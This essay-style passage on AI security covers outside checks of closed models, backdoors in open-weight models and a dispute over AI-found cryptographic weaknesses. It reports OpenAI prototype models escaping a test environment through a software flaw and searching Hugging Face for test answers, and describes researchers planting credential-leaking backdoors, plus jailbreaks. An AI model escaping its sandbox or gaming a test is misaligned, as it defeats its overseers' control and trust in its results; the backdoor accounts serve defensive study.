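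Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a supplier's systems, which suggests that it had not detected the group on its own. Nobody has shown that the group attacked anyone. But curious amateurs got past the restriction within a day, so a criminal gang or a spy agency might have done the same without telling a journalist.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can query a closed model, so outsiders can count how often it refuses, look for ways around its safeguards, and measure how well it writes code or finds flaws. They can't inspect its training data or internal activity, or easily confirm that the model hasn't changed since they tested it. They also have to rely on the company's account of its monitoring, and they can't test models that the company uses only internally.

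Researchers have found faults even with limited access, as Amazon's did when they discovered a jailbreak in Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own models but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. A company has little reason to invent praise for a competitor, so the result is fairly credible. But the tests were voluntary for both companies.

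Outsiders had no such chance before the attack on Hugging Face. One of the models responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring the prototype's hacking ability with the usual filters switched off, in a test environment with no direct internet connection. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, another company's program that OpenAI used to fetch software. They then looked on Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

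OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it also admitted that it could have reacted sooner. Its security team had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intruder by the time the team contacted it. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, to assess how the models had behaved. Such an assessment can correct a company's own account, but it comes after the damage and covers what the company agrees to show.

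Garrity was able to check Glasswing from outside because Anthropic published a register of findings, though it contained only 7,349 of the 37,966 that the company reported. Anthropic has good reason to withhold many of the others, since they may describe unfixed flaws. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether they contain as many duplicates and mistakes as the ones in the register.

Researchers can study open-weight models without the developer's permission, but they need tools and time. A paper by Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and other researchers finds little work on safety tools designed for these models, and lists 16 unsolved technical problems in areas such as training data, training methods and testing. Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look in the right place, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's public code showed.

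### When many defenders depend on the same model

Supporters of open weights warn that a few closed providers are shared points of failure, and Hugging Face's experience adds to that argument. Filters do not fail at random, so accounts at three companies may protect a customer less than expected. If each company refused a tenth of legitimate security requests at random, all three would refuse only one in a thousand. If all three block stolen attack code for the same reason, however, the third account adds almost nothing, and customers are likely to discover this in an emergency.

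Open-weight models avoid this dependence on a provider, but their users can share the same flaws. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the digital bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 per cent. Nearly six in ten senior executives in a Capgemini survey planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. If many of these companies choose the same model, a flaw in its weights will affect all of them, as the Log4j flaw affected companies using that software, and each will have to replace its own copies.

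Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation told the same outlet that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, which also lets people fix them. This is truer of the software around a model than of its weights, where some faults are almost impossible to see.

### What openness costs defenders

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia, which had led the open letter in July, published guidance on the risks of using open-weight models. Its main point is that organisations running these models may have to supply protections that a closed provider would normally handle. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* lists input filters, output checks, limits on who may use the model and how often, and human supervision. Organisations also have to watch for reports of new weaknesses and act quickly, because attackers read them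 too.

The guidance tells users to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a file came from before testing what it does. Someone may have altered the model before it reached the user, and the altered copy may seem to work perfectly, because fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without harming its performance. If the developer attaches a cryptographic signature, the user's computer can confirm that the file is exactly the one the developer published. The guidance says users should record a missing signature as an unresolved risk.

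Testing cannot replace the signature because it can miss backdoors. Someone who plants a backdoor trains the model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then to do something harmful. If the trigger is a string of eight random letters, there are 26^8 possible strings, or about 209 billion. A tester who tried a million of them would have roughly a one in 209,000 chance of finding it.

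Planting a backdoor is not hard. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. They ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and it leaked the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The researchers thought that almost none of the security tools companies use would detect this.

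Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe reached a similar result with a different method, BadEngram. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a built-in memory that helps them recall what they learned in training. The researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing this memory, in one experiment altering only about 0.02 per cent of the model's weights. Both results come from experiments, not attacks on real companies, so they show that backdoors are practical but not how common they are.

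Attackers have already exploited people's trust in familiar names. A fake OpenAI project trended on Hugging Face before anyone found malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. Some developers also distribute models as Pickle files, which can run hidden programs as soon as a user opens them. Checking signatures and using formats that hold only numbers would prevent most of these attacks.

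A signature doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor or trained on data that someone else had poisoned. F5's researchers raised this concern about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers seldom disclose their training data. They added that American and European models have security limitations too. Customers of a closed model don't know its training data either, and they can't examine the weights for signs of tampering. But the provider can replace a faulty model for everyone at once, if it discovers the fault and is honest about it.

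Defenders can reduce the danger of a backdoored model without finding the backdoor. The model in ProjectDiscovery's experiment could give away credentials because the programming tool let it read them. If an investigator runs a model on a machine that has only the logs and no network connection, a hidden instruction can't make the model send data to an attacker. The model could still give a false answer, so a person should check its most important conclusions against the logs.

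### Flaws, methods and the cryptography dispute

In December 2026 a dispute broke out over AI companies' discoveries in cryptography. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing how well their models could find shortcuts, and they handled the results differently depending on whether anyone was using the broken scheme.

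In July, Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview helped its researchers find. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them put nobody in danger.

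It also allowed outsiders to check the claims without access to the model. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, explains that the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only reduces the effort needed, in a more subtle way. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right claim.

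In November Anthropic took more care with a more sensitive result. It concerned lattices, the regular grids of points on which some of the new post-quantum standards rely. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption. Anthropic showed the result privately to several cryptographers before publishing it on 30 November. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks, so the standards were safe.

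Rumours of a disaster had spread before publication, partly because people noticed the panel's new website. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames impatient commentators and praises the panel. Private review gave experts time to judge the result, and publication then showed that the rumours were wrong.

The December dispute concerned separate findings, which remain secret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, though American officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and "valid", according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic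 to suspend AI cryptography research, or to leave it to small teams that worked closely with the agency.

Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended continued testing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the statement appeared to confirm that the tests were under way.

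The companies cited support from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had responded to the government's warning a day earlier. Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers.

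Keeping the weaknesses secret is easy to justify. No patch can repair a mathematical weakness, so every organisation that uses the affected method has to replace it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Replacement also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and could read later. Defenders lose little by not knowing the details, because the advice would be the same if they did, but they have to take the urgency on trust. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been told of something very serious and could not yet share all the details, according to Proto Thema's *Τι φοβούνται οι δημιουργοί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης;*.

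The case for hiding the methods is less clear. A rival who knew how the companies had used their models might find the same weaknesses sooner, which is a good reason for silence during the move to new standards. But the methods will still be useful afterwards, both to attackers looking for weaknesses in the new standards and to academics who want to find them first. There is therefore no obvious point at which to end the secrecy, as there is with a flaw once nobody depends on the broken system, and the companies have not announced one. They have also withheld the dates, so it is impossible to check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

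A pause in research would go further by stopping even the companies from learning what is weak. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. He adds that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. A pause leaves less to steal, but it protects the public only if other developers are unlikely to make the same discovery. If five developers each had an independent 20 per cent chance of making it within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that Goldwasser is right to doubt containment.

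The NSA's interests are mixed, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that only the agency and a few companies know about could help it spy, so its wish for secrecy doesn't prove that secrecy is best for defenders. Its public call to replace the affected systems counts against the suspicion that it wants secrecy in order to spy, since replacing them would destroy that advantage. But VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without explaining why it keeps this quiet. Defenders outside those talks don't know which models the government has stopped, or what those models could have found in their software.
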